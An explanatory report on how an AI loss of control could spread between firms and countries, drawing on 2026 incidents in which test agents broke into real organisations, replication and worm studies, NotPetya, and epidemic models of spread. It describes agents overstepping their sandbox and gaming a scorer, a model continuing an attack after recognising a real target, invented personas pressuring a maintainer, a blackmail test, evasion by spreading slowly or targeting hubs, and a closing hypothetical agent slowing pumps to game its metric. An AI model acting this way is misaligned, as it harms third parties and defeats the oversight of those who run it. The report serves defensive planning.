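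Hugging Face's defenders shut the agents out, but most of the agents had already stopped running. A large share stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the runs, since the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline. If so, Hugging Face was lucky, because its staff would otherwise have had to shut out several hundred more agents, with the coordinators still directing them.

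The agents' narrow aim of passing a test probably limited the harm more than anything else. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to obtain the flags, which *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says they found within four hours of the first message on the board. They did not use it because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, without attacking Hugging Face.

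Because the agents had a narrow goal, they did little with what they took. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. When Hugging Face's systems turned out to contain nothing useful about the scorer, at least one of the agents directing the work seemed to lose interest.

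But the agents' aim did not limit the access they acquired. At the peak they held keys to Hugging Face's private network, its code and its staff messaging system, and agents with a more destructive purpose could have used the same keys. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot".

### Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

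OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and within a day found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the environments connected to the internet, so the models reached these organisations without escaping. Claude had been told in its instructions that there was no connection.

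The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data at a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. It noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it.
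- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. A later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had mainly blamed the test set-up, saying the models believed they were in an exercise. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that in September Anthropic admitted it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and named recklessness as one of the problems.

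Meta's case became public on 6 August. A source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company during a test and changed that company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular had again supplied the test environment and that the firm called the problem the "exact same" one Anthropic had disclosed. This is a small common-cause failure, in which a shared supplier's mistake affected both Anthropic and Meta without anything passing between them.

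The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them, much as agents at OpenAI had used the leftover keys. The activity began on 25 July. A general security monitor flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

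None of the four cases appears to meet the International AI Safety Report's narrow definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute could all stop their agents within a day of recognising the problem, and nothing in Meta's August statement suggests that it had more difficulty. The looser definitions catch more:

| Case | Time until the tester noticed | Code of Practice, read literally | Uuk and colleagues | International AI Safety Report |
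|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nine days from the break-in to the link with Hugging Face | Met | Met | Not met |
| Anthropic | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases | Doubtful | Met | Not met |
| Meta | Not given in August | Doubtful | Met | Not met on the known facts |
| UK AI Security Institute | About three days | Met | Met | Not met |

The Code's test is whether people could reliably direct the model. At OpenAI they clearly could not, because the agents ignored explicit rules about how to do the task. The Institute had not told its agents to leave real people alone, but it had given them an exercise on a simulated network, and they left that network. Anthropic's entries are doubtful because the models were roughly following their instructions, though in a place where nobody had meant them to. Meta's case appears similar. All four meet Uuk and colleagues' definition,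 since no developer had predicted what its models would do.

Gruetzemacher's term "sub-LOC" best describes OpenAI's position, because from the first alert on 27 June OpenAI could have regained control simply by ending the run.

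## The channels by which a local loss spreads

Ending the test would have stopped OpenAI's agents only because their models ran on OpenAI's own computers; copies elsewhere would have kept running. Copying is one of six channels through which a loss of control, or the damage from it, can spread beyond the firm, sector or country where it began. The others are trust between computer systems, shared components, physical and economic dependence, human helpers and the reactions of rivals.

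### Copies

An AI system that copies itself needs another computer with enough memory and suitable chips, which it must either pay to use or break into. Paying was still difficult in early 2025, when AISI tested five leading models on the separate skills that replication requires. The models could start up rented cloud machines and extract model weights from lightly secured systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long.

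Breaking in has since become easier. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Neither could reach its own weights, so both installed an open-weight model from the Qwen family. A smaller Qwen model copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate trial, after a single instruction, that model copied itself from Canada to the United States, then to Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

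Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to Mandiant, a security firm cited by Air and colleagues. Cost would hardly have slowed the chain either, because the smaller Qwen model runs on one data-centre chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built to plan its attacks with an open-weight model. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next unaided. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days. Where a machine was too weak to run the model, the worm controlled it from a stronger one it had already taken. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Defenders could stop older worms by fixing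 the few flaws they relied on, but this worm could try other attacks.

Both experiments favoured the attacker. Each server in Air and colleagues' tests had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. Guan and colleagues deliberately made their network vulnerable, although they also left out anything that would help the worm hide. Most importantly, people had ordered all these systems to spread. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is finding reachable, badly defended servers with the right chips.

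Household devices might remove that obstacle. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, think small models may be months away from spreading across smart ovens and cheap television boxes, doubling in number every few days. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, can already complete the whole process in Anthropic's tests, though the researchers had removed some security steps. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news article on the study, GLM-5.2 installed a small model on all eight machines of an isolated network in four of five runs, and on seven machines in the fifth.

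A network of such devices would be very slow. When the researchers ran a mid-sized model on 15 linked television boxes, which cost $55 each, it produced a word, or part of one, every two and a half seconds. They calculated that two million hijacked boxes would supply about as much computing as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, anyone can rent that much for $100 to $160 an hour. The boxes would add little to what a rogue system could do, but they would make it much harder to shut down, because no company or government could switch them all off.

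Companies can block copying by guarding their models' weights. They can also protect the machines a copy might move to by fixing flaws, checking the identity of cloud customers and dividing their networks into closed zones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses Guan and colleagues' worm and concludes that dividing networks this way, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen credentials still block the routes it spreads by. Guarding weights does not help when anyone may download the model. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, agents fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on.

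### Trust links

Every company gives some outsiders access to its computers with few checks, such as a supplier that sends software updates or a contractor with a password. Anyone who takes over the outsider's account or systems gets the same access. The company's machines need no special chips, because an attacker can control them from elsewhere. The agents of July 2026 moved between firms largely in this way, using credentials that people had left exposed.

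The most costly known case began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, when Russian military intelligence released the malicious software now known as NotPetya. It did so through a back door it had hidden in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that NotPetya demanded a ransom but kept no record of the keys needed to unlock victims' files, because its purpose was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices. Multinational companies were infected through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

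NotPetya spread inside a network in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows with EternalBlue, a tool that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked in April 2017. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but the patch didn't stop NotPetya from logging in with stolen passwords.

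Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had installed the patch. But an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged on to its M.E.Doc server the day before the attack, and NotPetya took his credentials from it. The malware infected 55,000 computers within seven minutes, Maersk's technology chief, Adam Banks, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of the company's 6,200 servers. Banks ordered a shutdown of the network, but it came too late to save much and took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*.

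Maersk had backups of some systems, but the index to them was on an infected server. It had also lost its directory, the database that records every user and machine and what each is allowed to do. One copy of the directory survived in Lagos because a power cut had taken the server there offline. An administrator removed the hard drive, and the company jet carried it to the recovery team. Banks thinks this saved up to four weeks.

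Maersk rebuilt its Windows systems from scratch instead of cleaning the infected machines, with about 10,000 outside staff helping its own 2,000. Crosignani and colleagues report that it rebuilt 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* puts the time at nine days, but Banks says the business was not fully back online for three months. According to Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, Maersk shipped only about 20% less than usual in the meantime because its staff did the work by hand.

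The usual estimate of the damage NotPetya caused worldwide is $10 billion. An FBI official gave that figure, for 300 victims, when the US Department of Justice announced charges against six Russian officers in 2020, Ward reported for the news site TribLive. The eight large listed companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied reported $1.8 billion in total, including $670 million at the drug company Merck and $400 million at FedEx. Maersk's share is uncertain. The company first reported up to $300 million, but in 2025 Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The security firm ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but that early figure cannot include the losses of the affected firms' customers, which economists worked out later.

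Tighter permissions would probably have prevented most of Maersk's losses. Banks guesses that NotPetya would have reached 400 to 500 machines if administrators had held their rights only for the length of each task. The advertising group WPP lost just $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its systems. Maersk later installed software that disconnects suspicious machines automatically. When malware related to NotPetya reached an employee's computer in Russia, it infected no others.

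NotPetya ran on fixed instructions, so it spread extremely fast wherever those instructions worked. An AI system would probably spread more slowly, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, but it could look for another way in when the first one failed.

### The same fault in many places

Systems can also fail together without infecting one another. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file for software that protects Windows computers. The file made Windows crash, and most machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines, hospitals and banks stopped work in many countries. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding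 Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

A failure can spread to any organisation that has the same component and is exposed to the same trigger. The BBC reported that China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage because few organisations there used the company's software. Disconnecting a machine that had already crashed would not have helped, since technicians often had to go to each one and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such update files in stages, so that a fault affects a few customers before it can reach the rest.

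A widely used AI model is a shared component, so if training gives it a harmful aim that appears only under certain conditions, every organisation using it already has the problem. The first country to lose control might be the first where those conditions occur. Neighbouring countries could cut all network connections to it and still be running the same model in their own ministries.

Buying from several suppliers may protect less than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors,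 even when different companies had built them on different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

These measurements come mostly from multiple-choice tests, and two models giving the same wrong answer is very different from operators losing control of both on the same day. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a utility can't use it to estimate how often its main system and its backup would fail together. But it is a reason for the utility to test whether the two fail on the same tasks before relying on the second as a backup. People who can still do the job by hand are a safer backup.

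### Power, payments and supplies

When a firm loses control of its AI, its customers may be unable to get electricity, deliveries or payment even if their own computers work normally. The shortage does most harm to customers who have no stock and no other supplier. It can reach them within seconds if the firm supplies power, or after weeks if it supplies spare parts.

The best measurement of this channel also comes from NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues compared customers of the firms it hit with similar companies and conservatively estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the losses reported by the firms that were hit. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. Many of these customers kept up investment and employment by drawing on their cash and existing credit lines. Some later dropped the supplier that had been hit.

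The researchers found no significant losses among the customers' own customers or among suppliers of the firms NotPetya had hit. That is good evidence that a shortage can fade quickly as it moves along a supply chain. However, this shortage lasted only weeks, and the banks were working normally. If banks had been the sector that lost control of its AI, companies would have lost the credit they relied on to get through the shortage, as well as their supplies. Power grids and financial markets can also spread a failure much faster than shipping does.

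Stocks, second suppliers and credit block this channel, but a quarantine can overwhelm all three. A government that closed its ports and payment systems to a neighbour in order to contain a rogue AI would itself cause the shortages. Port authorities, by contrast, let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards, and Banks says that 95% of its containers arrived on time.

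A shortage could lead to a loss of control if, for example, people in the crisis handed work to agents that nobody had time to check.

### Helpers

An AI system that cannot get through a firewall may get someone with access to carry it past, by persuading, paying or frightening them. The drive from Lagos, which held a copy of a directory, crossed two continents by aeroplane while Maersk's network was down. A small model's weights would fit on a drive just as easily.

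There is some evidence for each of these. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 models, and found that extra training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, in a test where researchers helped it, GPT-4 got a worker on an odd-job site to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. In a test described in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Claude Opus 4 read invented emails saying that it would soon be replaced and that an engineer was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair.

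Everything these people had to do was less risky than smuggling weights out of a guarded building. During AISI's exercise, an agent invented colleagues to put pressure on a maintainer, who refused. Requiring two people for any dangerous step is a sensible precaution, since the system then has to persuade both. Training users to recognise manipulation would also help.

People may also protect a system without being recruited by it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. GPT-4o was a chatbot that many people were fond of, but a system that paid pensions on time would have far more supporters. Politicians abroad might defend it too, if their own voters used something similar. A system could recruit one helper in an afternoon, but a movement of this kind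 would probably take months or years to form.

### Rivals

News of a loss of control could prompt a rival company or government to rush out its own system, or to copy or attack the one that escaped control. No rival has yet had to respond to a loss of control in the narrow sense, so the evidence comes from other kinds of shock.

Companies hurry to match their rivals. Google announced its chatbot Bard ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. States and criminals also copy what works. Hackers leaked the EternalBlue exploit in April 2017, and the WannaCry worm was using it by May and NotPetya by June. States have also struck first, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the attack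 pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme.

Governments already treat the most capable models as a security matter. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. It also describes Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. If American AI agents ran out of control, a foreign government might find it hard to tell whether it was seeing an accident or an attack.

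But rivals can also react well. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Early, credible information is probably the best way to stop a loss from spreading this way, and getting it requires keeping some communications open with the place that has lost control.

### Choosing which links to cut

Cutting network links can stop a loss from spreading through copies and trust links if it is done early enough. NotPetya overran Maersk's network in minutes, but the company took hours to disconnect it, so only an automatic cut or a network divided in advance could have stopped the spread in time. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains substantial resources before anyone detects it.

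The pattern of failures can give responders an early clue to the cause. Failures that follow connections between sites suggest copying or stolen credentials. If sites that share only their software fail together, the software is the likelier cause. If the cause is a shared model, responders have to withdraw it everywhere, including at sites that still seem healthy.

Where people depend on the affected place, cutting more of its links can do more harm than the AI system would have done. The most severe measures Gruetzemacher considers include shutting down power and production, which would endanger people on life support. He recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power in advance, partly so that leaders are able to order a shutdown if they need one.

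One incident can spread through several channels. NotPetya travelled through trusted software and then hurt companies whose computers it had never touched. Responders should therefore decide separately whether to cut each link. They might block data and credentials immediately but let food, fuel and ordinary payments through, and keep a telephone line open to the other side.

| Channel | Speed | Blocking measure | Best evidence |
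|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 30 to 60 minutes per copy in tests; days on household devices | Guarded weights, identity checks, patches, segmentation | Laboratory tests by Air and colleagues, Guan and colleagues and Zhou and Freeman |
| Trust links | Minutes | Temporary administrator rights, cancelled credentials, automatic disconnection | NotPetya at Maersk |
| Common-cause failure | Minutes to hours after an update or trigger | Staged releases, different models, manual fallback | The CrowdStrike outage; error comparisons by Kim and colleagues |
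| Physical and economic dependence | Seconds for power, weeks for goods | Stocks, second suppliers, credit | Customers' losses after NotPetya, measured by Crosignani and colleagues |
| People | Hours for one helper, months or years for a movement | Two-person approval, informed users | Staged tests of persuasion and blackmail; the return of GPT-4o |
| Rivals' reactions | Days to months | Early, credible information and open communications | Analogies such as EternalBlue and Osirak |

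## When spread dies out and when it takes off

A loss of control that reaches a second site may stop there or go on to thousands. Which of the two happens depends mainly on how many new sites each compromised site goes on to compromise before somebody cleans it. The average is called the reproduction number, R, a term from epidemiology. A site can be a firm, a data centre or a single machine, as long as the count uses the same unit throughout. In the simplest model, R is the product of three quantities:

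R = attempts per day × chance that each attempt succeeds × days until the site is clean

If R is 0.6, the first compromised site leads on average to 0.6 others, those lead to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 more, and so on. The average total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), or 2.5 sites including the first. Whenever R is below 1, this sum is finite and the spread always dies out.

When R is above 1, each generation is on average larger than the last. Spread can still fail early through luck, because somebody may clean the seed before any of its attempts succeed. Let q be the chance that spread dies out by itself. If the number of new cases follows a Poisson distribution, which suits many independent attempts with a small chance each, the seed compromises exactly k other sites with probability e^(−R) R^k / k!. Spread then dies out only if all k of those lines die out, which has probability q^k. Multiplying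 the two and adding up over every possible k gives

q = exp(R(q − 1))

The equation always has the solution q = 1. When R is above 1, it also has a smaller solution, which is the actual chance that the spread dies out.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented to show how the model works, and nobody has measured them for a real AI system. The system tries twice a day, from each site it holds, to break into another.

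| Chance of success | Days to clean | R | Chance of dying out | Average number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.6 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 11 | 2.2 | 16% | No limit in the model |
| 4% | 11 | 0.88 | 100% | About 8 |

In July 2026, roughly eleven days passed between the agents' first internet access from the rebuilt package service and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. That starting point is generous, since counting from the first escape on 26 May gives nearly eight weeks and an R of almost 11.

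With these attempt and success rates, R reaches 1 when sites take five days to clean. If the system made an attempt every half hour, defenders would have to clean sites in under five hours to keep R below 1.

The 16% chance of dying out assumes that only one site is compromised at the start. If three sites are compromised independently, all three lines of spread have to die out, and the chance falls to about 0.4%. The "no limit" result reflects a flaw in the model. Branching models of this kind have no built-in saturation, as *Heterogeneity matters* points out, but a sector with 200 firms runs out of targets. If all the firms were equally exposed and a cleaned firm couldn't be compromised again, an outbreak with R at 2.2 that took off would reach about 84% of them.

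Outcomes also vary widely around the average when R is just below 1. At an R of 0.88, about 41% of seeds never spread, while about 3% lead to more than 50 sites. A regulator who had seen a few small incidents could easily conclude that spread was under control, even though R was only slightly too low for it to take off.

Real sites also differ in how many others they can reach. According to *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*, this variation affects both how likely an outbreak is and how it unfolds, even when R is the same. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, measured the variation for monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, when most cases infected nobody and a few infected several. With that much variation, an outbreak with an R of 2.2 would have about a 67% chance of dying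 out instead of 16%. The outbreaks that survived would be harder to stop, because they would usually include a site that infected many others.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also show that the best estimate of R depends only on the average size of a chain of cases. Their estimate for monkeypox was 0.30, the same as they got from tracing who had infected whom. Regulators could estimate R for AI incidents in the same way, but firms would have to report small incidents too, because leaving them out would make the estimate too high.

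### How well the formula works

The formula works well for Code Red, a worm that infected about 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. The worm tried internet addresses at random, and about one in 11,930 belonged to a vulnerable machine. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi proved in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* that such a worm is certain to die out if each infected machine makes at most 11,930 attempts in total, but may not if machines make more. They proposed capping the number of different addresses a machine may contact over several weeks. With a cap of 10,000, Code Red would have had a 99% chance of infecting fewer than 360 machines. The cap works even if nobody knows which machines are infected, and spreading slowly doesn't help a worm evade it.

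At ten attempts a second, an infected machine makes 11,930 attempts in just under 20 minutes. Moore, Shannon and colleagues found the same limit by simulation in *Internet Quarantine*. Cutting off infected machines contained a worm like Code Red if the defence reacted to each one within 20 minutes, but with longer delays the worm kept spreading.

For AI agents, the inputs are much less certain. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) study how an unsafe plan could pass from one agent to another. Here R is the number of times a rogue agent hands on its work while it remains active, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the plan. They gave agents the history of another agent's half-finished harmful task and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents took the harmful action in 40% to 95% of these tests, compared with 0%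 to 5% on normal tasks. If recipients adopted plans 40% of the time in practice, R would exceed 1 once a rogue agent handed on its work more than 2.5 times on average. At 95%, just over one handoff would be enough. But a modified model wrote the harmful histories specifically for the tests, which did not check whether recipients passed anything on. Wu and colleagues say R has to be measured separately for each deployment.

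*AgentWorm* (2026) puts R between 21 and 32 for a worm that spreads among AI agents that are each in contact with five others. R is this high largely because the paper assumes that operators reset only 5% of infected agents in each round of contact, so an agent stays infected for about 20 rounds.

### Why hubs matter

So far every site has had about the same number of links. Real networks have hubs, such as a cloud provider or a software supplier with access to thousands of customers. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied an extreme case, in which most sites have few links and a small number have enormously many. They found that an infinitely large network of this kind has no threshold, so an infection can persist however weakly it spreads. At low rates, though, it infects only a tiny share of sites.

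The reason is that a link picked at random is more likely to lead to a hub than to an ordinary site, simply because hubs have more links. An infection therefore tends to reach hubs early, and each hub then exposes many others. If λ is the average number of times an infected site would transmit along one link before somebody cleans it, the threshold is

λ = (average number of links) / (average of the squared number of links)

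Squaring the number of links gives hubs far more weight. In an invented network of 10,000 sites, 9,900 have four links each and 100 hubs have 100 each, for an average of about five. If every site had five links, the threshold would be 0.2, but the hubs lower it to 0.043. Protecting all 100 hubs completely raises the threshold to about 0.29, while protecting 100 sites at random leaves it almost unchanged.

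In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated an infection spreading through a network with hubs. Protecting sites at random failed to stop it even when an unrealistically large share of the network was covered, but protecting the best-connected sites first stopped it at about 16% coverage. The paper also notes that finite networks do have a threshold, which falls slowly as the network grows.

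Moore and colleagues found a similar advantage on a 2001 map of the real internet. When three-quarters of customer networks used filters that started to block a worm like Code Red after two hours, the worm still reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. The same filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5%. But even filters at the 100 largest providers left about 0.3% of routes between networks uncovered, and a worm ten times faster than Code Red spread through those routes to at least 18% of machines, however quickly the filters reacted.

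Defenders rarely have a complete map of who is connected to whom. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes a method that doesn't need one, in which defenders pick sites at random and protect one neighbour of each. Those neighbours tend to be hubs, the sites with many connections. A regulator could do much the same by asking a sample of firms which suppliers have access to their systems, then inspecting those suppliers.

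### Failures without any spread

R measures only spread from one site to another, so it does not measure common-cause failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster, which their baseline leaves out because it assumes failures are independent.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for this. It divides each site's failures into those that happen independently and a fraction, β, that affect every site at once. Suppose ten utilities use the same dispatching model, each has a 1% chance of losing control of it in a given year, and β is 0.1. The chance that a shared cause makes all ten lose control that year is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. If their failures were all independent, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰.

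Adding more utilities does not reduce the chance that all of them fail together, which is still 1 in 1,000 with a hundred utilities on the same AI model. Only a lower β or a more reliable AI model reduces it, and nobody has measured β for AI systems. The beta-factor model is also crude, because it does not allow for a shared fault that hits only some sites, such as six out of ten.

### Why R changes against an adversary

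Code Red behaved the same way throughout, but an AI system that works against human control can change all three terms of the formula.

The AI could spread more slowly to avoid being noticed. If it makes half as many attempts a day and defenders take twice as long to notice, R stays the same. If they take three times as long, R rises by half.

An adversary could also choose its targets. In the last row of the worked example, each site makes 22 attempts in eleven days, and 4% of them succeed. Those attempts are too few to sustain an outbreak if the targets are random, but if all 22 are aimed at a single hub, there is a 59% chance that at least one succeeds, provided that each attempt is independent of the others. Individual attacks by Guan and colleagues' worm often failed, but its copies kept returning to difficult machines until an attack worked.

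It could also react to defences. Moore and colleagues found that a filter that recognises a worm's code could contain Code Red if it started within two hours of the outbreak. A worm that rewrites itself for every machine would defeat the filter, and defenders would again have only 20 minutes to respond.

The number of agents may also matter. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that pool their discoveries, so that a larger group is more likely to break into the computers it needs to run more agents. A group shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. In the paper's example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that they have a 10% chance of success, but they need a 20% chance to replace their losses. The critical size is then about 463 agents. This figure is very sensitive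 to how much agents gain from working together, and doubling that gain would lower it to about 86.

Crawley and Tanaka do not say that current agents are near such a threshold. They assume that targets never run out and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one, which both favour growth. Their advice to test larger groups is still sound. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

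### Conditions for staying bounded

A local loss is more likely to stay bounded under five conditions:

- **Detection is fast.** Staff have to clean a site before it has compromised, on average, one more. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity, and expects them to pause it if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. These are targets, and they do not cover time lost before the monitors notice anything.
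- **Trusted links are few.** A stolen password that opens 50 other sites provides 50 attempts with a high chance of success.
- **Systems vary.** Variety lowers the chance of shared failure and defeats a worm with only one method of attack. It is weaker protection against AI, since Guan and colleagues' worm spread across a network of differing machines.
- **Hubs have the best protection.** They need it before an incident begins, because an infection is likely to reach them early.
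- **No stock of dormant copies remains.** With R at 0.88, every copy that wakes up starts a new chain averaging eight sites. Old computer viruses lasted a long time in this way. In records from 1996 to 2000, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found typical lifetimes of six to 14 months, although software to remove a virus was usually available within days or weeks.

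## Separating computer networks

Industrial firms limited the trusted links between their computers long before anyone worried about AI agents. Water plants, refineries and power stations keep the computers that run pumps, valves and turbines, known as operational technology (OT), apart from the ones that handle email and invoices. They do this by dividing the network into zones with few, guarded links, which is called segmentation. If an AI agent on the office network gets out of control, segmentation should keep it away from the machinery.

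### Zones and guarded links

Many operators describe their networks with the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s and ranks equipment by how close it is to the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. In a water plant they would look roughly like this:

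| Level | Equipment | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pumps, valves, chlorine sensors | None, but the sensors supply training data |
| 1 | Small controllers that open a valve or dose a chemical | Simple models that spot odd readings |
| 2 | Control-room screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision and records for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
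| 4 and 5 | Email, billing, purchasing | Language models and agents |

Safety systems, which shut down a process when a pressure or dose becomes dangerous, should run on their own hardware in a separate network zone.

IEC 62443, the main international standard for industrial security, lets operators decide how to divide their networks based on their own risks. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a path for data between zones. Each zone gets a target level, from 1 for protection against accidents to 4 for protection against highly skilled attackers with ample resources. On this scale, attackers' skill and resources rise together, but cheap AI agents may let attackers with few resources carry out highly skilled attacks.

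A firewall usually protects a conduit by letting through only the kinds of traffic on its list. Many operators also put a buffer zone between the office and plant networks, so that no office computer connects directly to a controller. A one-way link, or data diode, is stricter because it has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side. Sensor readings can leave the plant, but no data can return through the link.

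Separating passwords matters as much as separating the wiring. Suppose an intruder has to get past three barriers and has a one in ten chance of getting past each. If the chances are independent, the intruder gets past all three in one of every 1,000 attempts on average. But if one administrator's password opens all three, an intruder with a one in ten chance of stealing it has the same chance of getting past them all. Plant accounts therefore have to be separate from office accounts.

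### A misbehaving tool in the office

Suppose a water utility gives an AI agent the job of maintaining its pumps. The agent runs in the office network, where it reads a copy of the plant's sensor data, writes work orders and buys parts. Managers judge it by how rarely the pumps fail. The agent works out that pumps last longer when they run less, and starts looking for a way to slow them down.

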